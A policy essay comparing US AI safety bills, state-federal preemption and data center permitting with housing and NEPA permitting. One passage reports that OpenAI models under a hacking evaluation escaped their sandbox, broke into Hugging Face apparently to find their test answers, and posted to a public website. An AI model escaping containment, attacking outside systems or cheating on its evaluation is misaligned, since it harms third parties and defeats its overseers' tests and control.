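The MONITOR Act would require approval before an AI model is released. On December 3, Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's press release announcing the bill. Hashim and colleagues write that private verification organizations would test a model and its developer would need a license to release it. They add that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

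The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced its outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The outline includes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". Jacobs and Don Beyer are Democrats, and Celeste Maloy is a Republican from Utah. Maloy says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, inside or outside the company. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to other people. Most of these measures would take effect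 after 18 months, but the emergency power would take effect almost immediately.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, require limits on how fast a company's models improve or on the inputs used to develop them. Those inputs presumably include computing power, so CAISI could impose something like the cap Wiener wants.

### The rules compared

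| Rule and status | What it regulates | Who can block the work | Must work wait? | Paperwork or hazard | Deadline for a decision | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary housing approval | One site | Planning commission, city council, courts | Yes | Paperwork and taste | Yes, but often extended | Almost anyone in California |
| NEPA review | A federal decision on a project | Agency, courts | Yes | Paperwork | One or two years, extendable | People the decision harms |
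| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Costly models, from training onward | A court, if the attorney general asks | Only for the developer's own precautions | Both | No approval needed | Attorney general |
| SB 53 (in force) | Frontier models and their developers | Nobody | No | Paperwork | No approval needed | Attorney general; employees over retaliation |
| RAISE Act (in force January 2027) | Frontier models and their developers | Nobody | No | Paperwork | No approval needed | Attorney general; the new office enforces some duties |
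| SB 315 (in force January 2027) | Frontier models and their developers | Nobody | No | Paperwork, with an audit | No approval needed | Attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Frontier models | Commerce Department | Only if the government orders it | Mostly paperwork; hazard for an order | No approval needed | Government; a developer could contest an order |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Frontier models | Commerce Department | Yes, for approval | Hazard | None reported | Government; perhaps outsiders who oppose an approval |
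| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier models and the pace of development | Commerce Department | Yes, for tests | Hazard | None reported | Government; people a model harms |

The paperwork column is awkward for defenders of the lighter laws. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for a missing report, a false statement or a broken promise, but not just for releasing a dangerous model. In that respect SB 53 is closer to NEPA than the MONITOR Act is. The stricter bills target the hazard more directly but involve more waiting. A rule about real danger requires somebody to judge the danger, and that judgment has to come before the release if it is to prevent harm.

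The state laws still avoid NEPA's main fault, because no outsider can turn a gap in the paperwork into a delay. A rival company or a data center's neighbor who thinks a safety framework is thin cannot sue over it under SB 53, and the release would go ahead anyway. Kevin Frazier warns that light procedures grow heavier, and NEPA's did. But Congress left open in NEPA whether outsiders could sue, while California and Illinois gave enforcement to the attorney general alone, and SB 315 creates no right for private parties to sue. Courts would therefore find it much harder to open these laws to outsiders. A legislature could still do so by amending them, and an abundance liberal who supports SB 53 ought to oppose that amendment. In New York, the requirements are more likely to grow through the new office, which can write rules without going back to the legislature.

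### One building and one model

Suppose a developer wants to build 100 apartments in a Californian city. The project needs the planning commission's approval and doesn't qualify for the CEQA exemption that the state gave to much urban housing in 2025.

The planning department has 30 days to decide whether the application is complete. If it finds something missing, the developer resubmits and the department gets another 30 days. The city then prepares an environmental impact report, for which the law allows a year. The planning commission holds a hearing, where neighbors can ask it to refuse the project or cut it to 60 apartments. If it approves all 100, a neighbor can appeal to the city council, which can also refuse the project. With one month for the application, twelve for the report and three for the hearing and the appeal, the developer waits 16 months even though everyone has followed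 the rules.

Opponents then usually have 30 days to sue over the environmental report. A lawsuit doesn't automatically stop construction, but a bank may not lend money for a building whose approval a judge could cancel. If the case takes two years, the total wait is 40 months. If the judge finds a gap in the report, the city has to fill it and vote again. The planning commission, the council and a judge could each have stopped the building, and one neighbor could have delayed it for two years.

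Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a frontier model under SB 53. It doesn't need anyone's permission to begin training. It tests the model in whatever way its published framework describes, and posts a transparency report on the day of release. No official, auditor or neighbor has to approve the release, so only someone inside the company could stop it. If the model later causes a critical safety incident, the company has 15 days to report it. If the company hides the incident, the attorney general can sue for a fine but has no power under SB 53 to withdraw the model.

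If the same model needed approval before release, the company would finish training and then hand it to an approved tester or to government evaluators. If testing took 30 days and the regulator took another 60 to decide, the company would wait 90 days when everything went well, far less than the apartment builder. The tester could hold up the release by not finishing, and the regulator could do so by refusing approval or by asking for more tests, which it could keep doing if no deadline applied.

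A 90-day wait can hurt the model more than a 16-month wait hurts the apartments. A building that will stand for 50 years loses less than 3 percent of its useful life to a 16-month delay. If a model leads its rivals for only six months, a 90-day wait uses up half of that lead. This is the best reason for accelerationists to care about short delays. It is weaker if every company has to wait equally long, because the rivals' next models will also be late, though users still get each improvement three months later.

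Outsiders might also be able to challenge a model's approval in court. People harmed by a federal regulator's approval can generally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress provides otherwise. In 2022, for example, doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion sued to undo the FDA's 2000 approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. A federal judge suspended the approval, higher courts kept the drug on sale, and in 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the case because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the approval had harmed them. NEPA might apply too. Drug approvals count as federal actions under NEPA, and the FDA has had to exempt most of them by category. Opponents of data centers could argue that the government must study a model's use of electricity and water before licensing it. They might well lose, but such lawsuits can cause trouble even when they fail, as they do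 for the apartment builder.

Requiring approval for AI models could also create a backlog. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. But the number of models may grow quickly. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above the threshold of 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, or nearly 60 new ones a year. An office that could review five models at once, at 60 days each, would decide about 30 a year. If Congress required approval above that threshold and never raised it, the office would fall further behind each year. Without any new vote, a rule meant for a few frontier models could come to cover many that were no longer at the frontier, and these would make up a growing share of the backlog.

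### Drugs are products too

Abundance liberals can't defend approval before release simply by calling it product safety, because drug approval is also product safety and abundance writers have long complained that it is too slow. Drug approval has few of the faults of a zoning hearing. One expert agency decides whether the drug is safe and works, with a target of ten months for an ordinary review and six for an urgent one. Critics complain that the agency is too cautious. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, the public knows whom to blame, but hardly anyone notices the people who died while a good drug waited. An AI regulator would face the same pressure. The public would blame it for a cyberattack by a model it had approved, but nobody would learn what discoveries a delayed model might have led to.

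An abundance liberal who wants faster drug approval and also wants approval for AI models therefore has to explain how drugs and AI differ. The best explanation is that a drug mostly endangers the patient, who can weigh the risk with a doctor, while a dangerous model can hurt people who never used it. This helps explain why someone might let dying patients try unproven drugs but would not let a company release a model that could help make a biological weapon. It doesn't justify delaying a model whose main risk is giving its own users bad advice, and an AI regulator could still be as cautious as the FDA.

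### Where the permitting analogy fits

The analogy to building permits fails for SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 because nobody can use these laws to stop a release. An abundance liberal who supports them therefore isn't accepting in AI what they condemn in housing. The laws do impose costs, and a critic may reasonably think that the reports are a waste of time.

SB 1047 only partly resembles a building permit. It required developers to take precautions before training, and opponents could fairly call "unreasonable risk" vague, as builders do with "neighborhood character". But a vague standard does less harm when the developer applies it first and only the attorney general can challenge the result. The FRONTIER Act is also closer to car safety law than to a building permit, since its emergency orders resemble recalls. It would become more like a permit if officials began issuing orders routinely,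 or if companies felt they needed informal permission to avoid one.

The MONITOR Act requires a permit, and it is also a product safety rule. Its permit is better than the ones most housing developers get, because it concerns a real hazard and one regulator makes the decision. Abundance liberals don't oppose every kind of permit. SB 35, which Wiener wrote in 2017, gives qualifying housing by-right approval. A city has 90 days to finish reviewing a building with 150 or fewer apartments, and CEQA doesn't apply. An abundance liberal could support the MONITOR Act on similar terms, with published standards, a firm deadline and narrow limits on who may sue.

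Some of California's housing deadlines work because a city that misses them loses its chance to object. This part of the housing remedy won't transfer easily to AI. Approving an ugly apartment building by default does little harm, but an AI regulator can't safely let a dangerous model through because its staff ran out of time. The FDA doesn't automatically approve a drug when it misses a target either. Instead, since 1992 it has charged drug companies fees that pay for more reviewers. An AI regulator could do the same, and Congress could require it to give written reasons for every extension.

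The SAFE AI Act draft resembles a permit system more than the MONITOR Act does. Because it covers use inside the company, a developer might have to wait before its own researchers could use a new model, which would delay any work that depended on it. The draft's tests and liability rule still address hazards, but its limits on growth are harder to defend as product safety. Like Wiener's cap, they could hold back a company whose models had passed every test. A supporter would have to argue that tests may fail to catch the danger in very rapid progress.

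## Whether differing state AI laws resemble local zoning

Scott Wiener spent years persuading California to overrule its cities on housing. Newsroom America reports that he now opposes broad federal preemption of state AI laws and says that states serve as laboratories. (Preemption means that a higher government's law overrides a lower government's.) An accelerationist can fairly ask why the laboratory argument doesn't also apply to cities' housing rules.

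The charge borrows the YIMBY account of the housing shortage. A city that allows new apartments gets the traffic, while many of the people who would benefit live somewhere else. Each city therefore has a reason to refuse, and when hundreds do, the state runs short of homes. YIMBYs concluded that the state had to decide. Frazier makes a parallel argument when he calls for a federal baseline to replace a "chaotic patchwork" of state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, also talks about preempting "bad local policies" on AI.

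### How Wiener's housing laws overrule cities

California gives every city a target for new homes. Wiener's SB 35 requires a city to approve housing projects that meet its own written rules, without discretionary review, but only if the city has fallen behind its target.

SB 79, from 2025, goes further by overriding the written rules themselves. It sets heights and densities that cities must allow near rail stations and fast bus lines in the state's most urban counties, up to nine stories beside the busiest stations. A city may write its own plan that moves density from one block to another if total housing capacity doesn't shrink and the state approves.

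Both laws work in one direction. A city may allow more homes than the state requires, but not fewer.

### From the moratorium to the bills of 2026

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's main budget bill. Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that they added it so quietly that most of the opposition came after the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium. Bernie Sanders and union leaders opposed the moratorium from the left, and Steve Bannon from the right. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it.

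Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws. The deal collapsed within hours, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then sought a uniform national policy through an executive order on December 11, 2025. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, so this one directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal broadband money to the content of those laws. Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026) quotes Wiener's reply that Congress was refusing to act while forbidding the states to act, which he called "absurd". In *Risk Assessment*, he told The New Republic that the push for preemption was like *Night of the Living Dead* because "it keeps coming back".

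The proposal to override state AI laws came back in 2026, this time attached to federal rules. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a House Democratic commission on AI refused to support it, and that the AFL-CIO, the ACLU and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposed its preemption of state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that offered much more in exchange for overriding state AI laws. It would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. By December, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws.

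### Preemption that leaves no rule

Wiener can consistently support SB 79 and oppose the 2025 moratorium, because SB 79 replaced city rules with a state rule, while the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them.

But YIMBYs sometimes support preempting local rules without replacing them. In 2022 California stopped cities from requiring parking in most new buildings near public transit, and it didn't set a state requirement instead. YIMBYs welcomed the change. So an abundance liberal can't consistently hold that a higher government must always replace the rules it removes.

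The better answer depends on what happens when preemption removes a rule and nothing replaces it. A builder who provides too little parking will have trouble selling the apartments, so the market does much of what the parking rule was supposed to do. Dean Ball's point about liability suggests that the market won't do the same for AI catastrophes, because no company could pay for one. The comparison therefore depends on how dangerous frontier AI is. Someone who thinks it poses little danger can consistently support preempting both local zoning and state AI laws.

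### Once Congress offers a standard

Around the time of SB 1047, Wiener said in KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, "I would love to have one unified, federal law that effectively addresses AI safety." In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview about SB 53, he accepted that Congress has the power to take over the whole subject and said that 50 different sets of rules were "not ideal". He objected only to a watered-down federal law that overrode the states.

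By February 2026 he was asking for more, telling an audience in Washington that SB 53 would make a "good national standard" but shouldn't be the "exclusive approach". In other words, he wouldn't want Congress to adopt his own law if that stopped states from going further.

A federal AI law can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which doesn't. If Congress copied SB 53 as a floor, Illinois could keep its audits, but under a ceiling it would lose them. Wiener's housing law, SB 79, is a ceiling on how much a city may restrict building, so he can't object to ceilings as such. He also can't simply say that a lower government should always be free to protect its residents, because cities made that argument against SB 79.

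One of his two better arguments is that AI changes much faster than housing does. A height limit that made sense in 2025 will probably make sense in 2035, but Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had become documented concerns about a year later. If Congress never revised a ceiling, it could soon stop states from addressing the most important dangers. Congress does have a poor record here. Wiener pointed out that California passed laws on data privacy and net neutrality in 2018 and that Congress still hadn't passed either. This is a good argument against a permanent ceiling. It is weaker against the June draft, whose preemption would have ended after three years, though that is a long time in AI.

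His other argument, which he doesn't make in quite this form, is about who is harmed when a state or local government makes a bad rule. A town that blocks apartments keeps its quiet streets while other people pay the higher rents. California is in nearly the opposite position. If its AI law drove companies away, California would lose jobs and tax revenue, while much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people in other states. We should expect such a government to regulate too little rather than too much, and Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 fits that expectation. The argument is weaker for Illinois, which has much less of the industry to lose.

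Some supporters of AI safety rules object to the federal standard itself. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that nobody systematically checks whether developers comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. That is a reason to ask Congress for a better standard, but not to oppose preemption if Congress supplies one. The September draft, which included a power to block unsafe models, may have come close. A supporter of safety rules who rejects every federal standard, however strong, would be treating state power as an end in itself, which a YIMBY would have trouble defending.

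### One state's law and every developer

If one city refuses a builder, the builder can try another, so a housing shortage appears only after many cities have refused. A single state can affect AI much more than a single city can affect housing, because the state's law reaches every large developer that sells there. Wiener agreed with his interviewers that SB 53 has national effects. On this point, the case for preemption is stronger in AI than in housing.

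A company could respond to a strict state law by refusing to sell in that state. If a small state passed a very harsh law, its residents would probably lose the product while people in other states kept it, much as with a city that has strict zoning. But California has about 39 million people, and few companies would give up a market that large.

Alan Rozenshtein, who cohosted the *Scaling Laws* interview, suggested that states could regulate data centers, which affect the local electricity supply, and the use of AI in decisions such as hiring or renting. Connecticut, for example, now requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in certain layoffs (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). But the way Anthropic or OpenAI builds its next model affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California, and Rozenshtein asked whether that wasn't "kind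 of why we have Congress". Wiener largely agreed that Congress would handle this "in an ideal world", but he defended state action on the grounds that Congress doesn't work.

The history of SB 1047 supports him. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom about the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Two years later, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into another company, Mission Local asked the eight whether they had been right. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they didn't regret opposing the bill, and Khanna added that it was better to regulate at the federal level. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, so leaving the matter to Congress had meant two years without one.

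Frazier also pressed Wiener on why he is happy for a Californian AI law to change what companies do across the country when California objects to states that ban abortion trying to punish people elsewhere. Wiener replied that imprisoning someone in another state is very different from setting conditions for companies that choose to do business in yours. This distinction holds because a company can avoid SB 53 by not selling to Californians. He also said that helping someone get an abortion is good and a chemical attack is bad. Many people would agree, but this can't settle which government should decide, since a Texan legislator could be just as convinced that helping someone get an abortion is bad.

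The burden of 50 different state laws would depend on what they require. A developer can meet both New York's and California's deadlines for incident reports by meeting New York's, which is shorter, and can publish one safety framework for all the states that require one. Requirements for approval before release would be harder to satisfy together. If ten states each required approval and each independently refused 5 percent of models, only about 60 percent of models would pass all ten (0.95^10). In practice, more would pass, because regulators would look at similar tests and tend to refuse the same models. But every developer would still have to wait for the slowest of the ten regulators.

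Requiring a separate approval from each state would resemble the vetocracy that abundance liberals complain about. So an abundance liberal who wants approval before release should want a single office to grant it, and should accept preemption of state approval rules once a federal one exists. States could keep their disclosure and audit laws. The December bills don't make this distinction. Under the MONITOR Act, for example, a state could require its own approval on top of the federal license. Wiener could accept the distinction, because he has asked for his heaviest measures, the cap on computing power and the block on recursive self-improvement, at the federal level, and he opposes only "broad" preemption. If he defended every state's right to add its own approval or cap, the comparison with zoning would be a fair criticism of his position.

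### What SB 53 has cost developers so far

Frazier predicted that state AI laws would slow development to a crawl. SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, provides some experience to compare with his prediction.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that large developers have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and send the state summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office said the bill turned into law what companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to do voluntarily. If they were keeping their promises, the extra work was mostly writing things up for the public and the state.

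That cost would be roughly $10 million a year if a developer hired 20 people for the purpose at $500,000 each. This is 2 percent of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. The figure of 20 employees is a guess, and probably a high one. The estimate also leaves out the time researchers spend answering the compliance team's questions, which may matter more to a company in a hurry.

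Enforcement has put little pressure on anyone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report any of this to the state, because the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or other severe harm and excludes what happens during a safety evaluation.

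At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services confirmed that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Wiener had said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, but noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had published their frameworks. After the hack, he told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered it.

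The law missed the best-known AI incident of the year, so it can hardly have paralyzed the industry. But that failure should also trouble abundance liberals, who care about whether government does what it sets out to do and shouldn't be satisfied with a safety law just because it costs little.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over a hack involving its AI agent. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blames the hack on the company's lack of safeguards. The lawsuit could become expensive for OpenAI, but a state can sue over a break-in with or without a frontier AI law, so the expense isn't necessarily a cost of SB 53.

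Frazier also expected companies to abandon projects or move to friendlier states. SB 53 still covers a developer that leaves California but keeps selling there, so a departure would be poor evidence against the law. A model sold in Texas but withheld from California would be much better evidence, though the reason for withholding it would matter. KQED reports that OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted to a public website, and a company might pause a model for that reason with or without a law like SB 53.

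OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for this if it found SB 53 crippling. However, a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals would find harder to follow, so the request is better evidence of how the law affects OpenAI than of how it affects the industry as a whole.

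### Colorado's AI Act

Frazier's other example, the Colorado AI Act, supports part of his argument. Colorado passed it in 2024, mainly to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. That makes it a consumer protection law rather than an AI safety rule in the sense used here. It covered ordinary businesses that use AI as well as AI developers.

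Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June. In the *Scaling Laws* interview, Frazier described "a complete breakdown" in the state's efforts to work out how to implement it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed the act in May and replaced it with a new one. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) calls the original "never implemented" and its replacement narrower.

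The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but Mills wrote in October that the lawsuit had suspended enforcement. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, business groups were still asking the attorney general to reconsider the proposed rules, partly because they had little time to prepare.

So Frazier was right that a state can pass an AI law it can't carry out. But Colorado's procedures stalled the law rather than the AI industry. The act was never enforced, so enforcement can't have slowed anyone, though bad lawmaking may have led businesses to waste money preparing for rules that never took effect. Colorado also shows that opponents can delay a regulation much as neighbors delay an apartment building, by suing and asking for more time.

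### Why continued progress proves little

Companies kept releasing stronger AI models through November 2026, and Ziosi describes "striking advances" in mathematics, coding and other areas since SB 53 passed. AI development therefore didn't slow drastically in 2026, which rules out the most dramatic version of Frazier's prediction, at least for the laws now in force, but doesn't show that those laws had no drawbacks.

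To measure SB 53's effect, we would need to know how fast AI would have improved without it. Suppose a company planned to release a model on March 1 but needed another week to finish its transparency report. Users would get the model a week late, and a chart of AI progress over the year would look almost the same. Even if a law did considerable harm, the chart could still rise because better algorithms and more computing power were speeding up progress at the same time.

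Economists usually estimate a law's effects by comparing places that have it with places that don't. They can compare rents in Austin and San Francisco, for example, because each city's zoning applies only there. SB 53 doesn't allow this comparison because it applies to every major developer that sells to Californians. This also weakens Wiener's description of states as laboratories, since no other state can serve as a control group when one state's experiment applies to the whole country.

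Researchers could compare companies just above the $500 million threshold with companies just below it, but there are few of either, and they differ in many other ways. Company records would be more useful because they could show how many hours employees spent on compliance and whether anyone postponed a release because a report wasn't ready.

California may still learn a lot about risk, which is the main purpose of SB 53 in Ziosi's account. Later legislators could learn from companies' disclosures which dangers deserve a stricter rule, but not what drawbacks that rule would have, because SB 53 has no waiting period whose effects they could measure. An abundance liberal who wants approval before release would learn more from the FDA's backlogs. Lotz quotes Wiener as saying that "we are running out of time" and can't spend a year or two working out what to do. If Wiener is right, Congress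 will have to decide on his cap before anyone has good evidence of its drawbacks, which SB 53's first year can't provide.

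## Whether easing data center construction conflicts with regulating AI models

The computing power that Wiener wants Congress to cap comes from data centers, which need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. A permit for a power line can therefore affect how soon a company trains its next model. Data centers used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy estimates their share could rise to between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Anyone who wants both faster building and stricter AI rules has to decide whether to help companies build data centers.

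### What Thompson and the Institute for Progress want

Derek Thompson reasonably hopes that AI's demand for electricity will lead to permitting reform. Wind and solar farms have needed new power lines for years, but the people who would benefit are scattered and each would gain only a little. AI companies are few, rich and in a hurry, so they have a much stronger reason to lobby for the same lines.

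The Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation and infrastructure, proposed "special compute zones" in its *Compute in America* series. In these zones, federal agencies would help companies quickly get permits for clusters of AI chips that use at least five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The institute also wanted companies to better protect their models from theft.

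*It's now or never for permitting reform in Congress* (Stapp 2026) gives the reasoning behind the institute's wider work on permits. Alec Stapp, the institute's founder, thinks that substantive protections like those in the Clean Air Act have been worth far more than they cost, but he objects to procedural rules, above all NEPA's. Of the solar projects that needed a full environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018, he says, opponents sued over 64 percent and developers eventually canceled 32 percent. Those figures exclude solar projects that needed only a shorter review, but large projects matter a lot for the climate.

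### The permitting law of December 2026

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on December 3, 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had negotiated it. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, with 15 Democrats in favor, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. House Democrats voted 165 to 46 against the bill, according to Brown (2026), *Congress backs divisive reform to foundational environmental laws*.

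The law generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge a project's approval in court, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). They often had six years under the usual federal time limit. Lenders can therefore learn much sooner whether anyone will sue, though the deadline by itself doesn't shorten a case filed in time. The law also tightens the deadlines for agency reviews and exempts projects from NEPA when the federal government is only slightly involved. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, adds that the law makes permits harder for a president to cancel. Stapp was most pleased that it lets the federal government approve major power lines when states don't.

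The law both helps data centers and raises their costs. It requires federal regulators to make large data centers cover the cost of their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the Democratic negotiators, cites an estimate that data centers could pay about $55 billion toward power lines over ten years, about $35 billion more than under the old rules. That extra $3.5 billion a year would matter to households but wouldn't discourage an industry that spends hundreds of billions a year on construction. The law also offers local governments technical advice about data centers.

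Although most of BAAJA's text is about other things, Blum calls it "very much a data center bill" because a shortage of power is the main obstacle to new AI infrastructure. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) argues that the bill would give data centers some help, contrary to what some supporters claim, but that it isn't an unqualified gift to them.

Business groups, the AFL-CIO and the main clean power association supported the law. The Sierra Club, Earthjustice, the NAACP and many tribal leaders opposed it. Several Democrats said they wanted permitting reform but not this version, which Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada thought would undermine tribal sovereignty. Common Dreams' *Ezra Klein Is Dead Wrong on Permitting Reform* (2026) argues that Congress should kill the bill and try again after Trump leaves office because, it says, he would do everything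 he could to block clean energy in the meantime. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who helped negotiate BAAJA, had similar doubts but decided by November that clean energy couldn't wait. Mondaq's *data centers a driving force behind bipartisan permitting reform* quotes him earlier wondering why Democrats would want such a deal with an administration that "won't faithfully execute that law".

The law's passage partly supports Thompson's hope. According to Mondaq, lawmakers in both parties argued that data centers made permitting reform necessary. But data centers also gave the law's opponents their best issue. Heatmap News reports that, within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers in their public messages. Their choice of emphasis doesn't show that they were insincere about rivers or endangered species, but it suggests that AI's demand for electricity gained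 permitting reform powerful supporters and then made it unpopular with voters.

Abundance supporters can no longer treat data centers as unrelated to their movement, because the movement is claiming credit for the law, according to Political Wire's *Abundance Ups the Ante* (2026). Demsas had a better case in early 2026, when she told Gyauch-Lewis that the bills of core abundance groups had nothing to do with data centers, than she would have today.

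### Whether the law weakens limits as well as procedures

Some left critics see hearings, air rules and lawsuits as a community's defense against harmful projects. Abundance liberals can reply that they would cut procedures but keep the limits on pollution. But people disagree about whether BAAJA does that. Stapp writes that it maintains "all of the substantive environmental protections that exist today", while Regunberg says it will "eviscerate" the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act as well as NEPA.

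They can't both be right, and the dispute matters because these laws do much more than require paperwork. The Clean Water Act restricts what a company may put into a river, and the Endangered Species Act can forbid a project from wiping out a species. MPR News reports that BAAJA overhauls several environmental laws and that critics object to its changes to the Endangered Species Act. An abundance liberal who defends BAAJA as only removing procedure should therefore be able to explain why each change leaves the protection as strong as before. If a change weakens the protection, the defender has to argue that the new power lines are worth the loss.

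It is harder to accuse abundance of favoring the AI industry when a law also speeds up solar farms, pipelines and public transit. A better example of favoritism is the Protect American AI Act, which would have exempted data centers from key environmental laws, according to Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*. An abundance liberal would have trouble explaining why a data center deserved an exemption that a wind farm or a hospital didn't get. The director at the Foundation for American Innovation who asked Congress to exempt data centers from environmental review has the same problem, unless he would exempt those projects too.

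### What happened in Memphis

The best-known case of the harm critics have in mind is xAI's data center in southwest Memphis, near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood. Elon Musk's company announced the site in June 2024 and wanted more electricity than the local grid could quickly supply, so it brought in gas turbines, for which it had no air permit. County officials held that temporary turbines could run for up to 364 days without one.

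The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group working with residents, complained to the county that summer. In spring 2025 it published aerial images showing 35 turbines at the site, most of them running. In June 2025 the NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act. In July the county granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines, and the residents' side appealed.

This case supports part of each side's argument. The neighbors wanted the county to enforce an air pollution law of the kind that Stapp praises, and they didn't rely on NEPA, so an abundance liberal can take their side without changing position. But the county hadn't enforced the law on its own. Outsiders with a lawyer and a camera had to press it, and the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters for that reason. Someone who says "keep the limits and cut the lawsuits" needs to protect lawsuits that enforce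 a limit, or the limit will have little effect where officials are eager for investment.

BAAJA's 150-day deadline applies to challenges to approvals, so it probably wouldn't have stopped a lawsuit against turbines that ran without any approval. Still, Memphis shows how the deadline could hurt a poor neighborhood. The NAACP's notice came about a year after xAI announced the site. If the 150 days had started with the announcement, they would have ended about seven months before the notice. The group might have moved faster had it needed to, since lawyers were already involved in the first summer, but a neighborhood without that early legal help could easily miss the deadline.

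Gas turbines are also likely to appear in more places. According to an Earthjustice report cited in Heatmap News' *The Data Center Backlash Is Coming for Permitting Reform* (2026), 80 percent of planned data centers that bring their own power will rely on gas. New power lines could reduce the need for these turbines if the lines carry clean electricity and are finished in time. So people can cite Memphis in favor of permitting reform as well as against it.

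### Apartments, data centers and power lines

Americans have quickly turned against data centers. Heatmap News finds that 71 percent would oppose one near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier, and it has tracked fights in hundreds of towns. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a proposed site. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) lists ways local governments can restrict data centers, including moratoria, zoning, conditional permits and noise rules. The institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* calls on Congress to leave these decisions to states and localities. The Wilderness Society has called for a data center moratorium on the roughly half a billion acres of public land that the Interior Department manages.

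Towns use many of the same tools against data centers that suburbs use against apartments, and their incentives look similar. Abundance liberals therefore need to answer Gyauch-Lewis's question about how the two cases differ.

I would expect the best answer to start from why location matters.

People need apartments near their jobs, so building in rural Nevada can't make up for a refusal in San Francisco. A data center can often go hundreds of miles away without its users noticing. It also doesn't give its neighbors the benefits Klein values in dense cities. An abundance liberal can therefore accept a town's refusal of a data center more readily than its refusal of apartments, much as Klein exempts Big Sur.

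The case for overruling local objections is much stronger for power lines than for data centers, because a line from a windy plain to a city has to cross every county in between, and one refusal can stop the whole line. BAAJA roughly follows this distinction by giving the federal government a backstop power over lines but offering towns advice about data centers.

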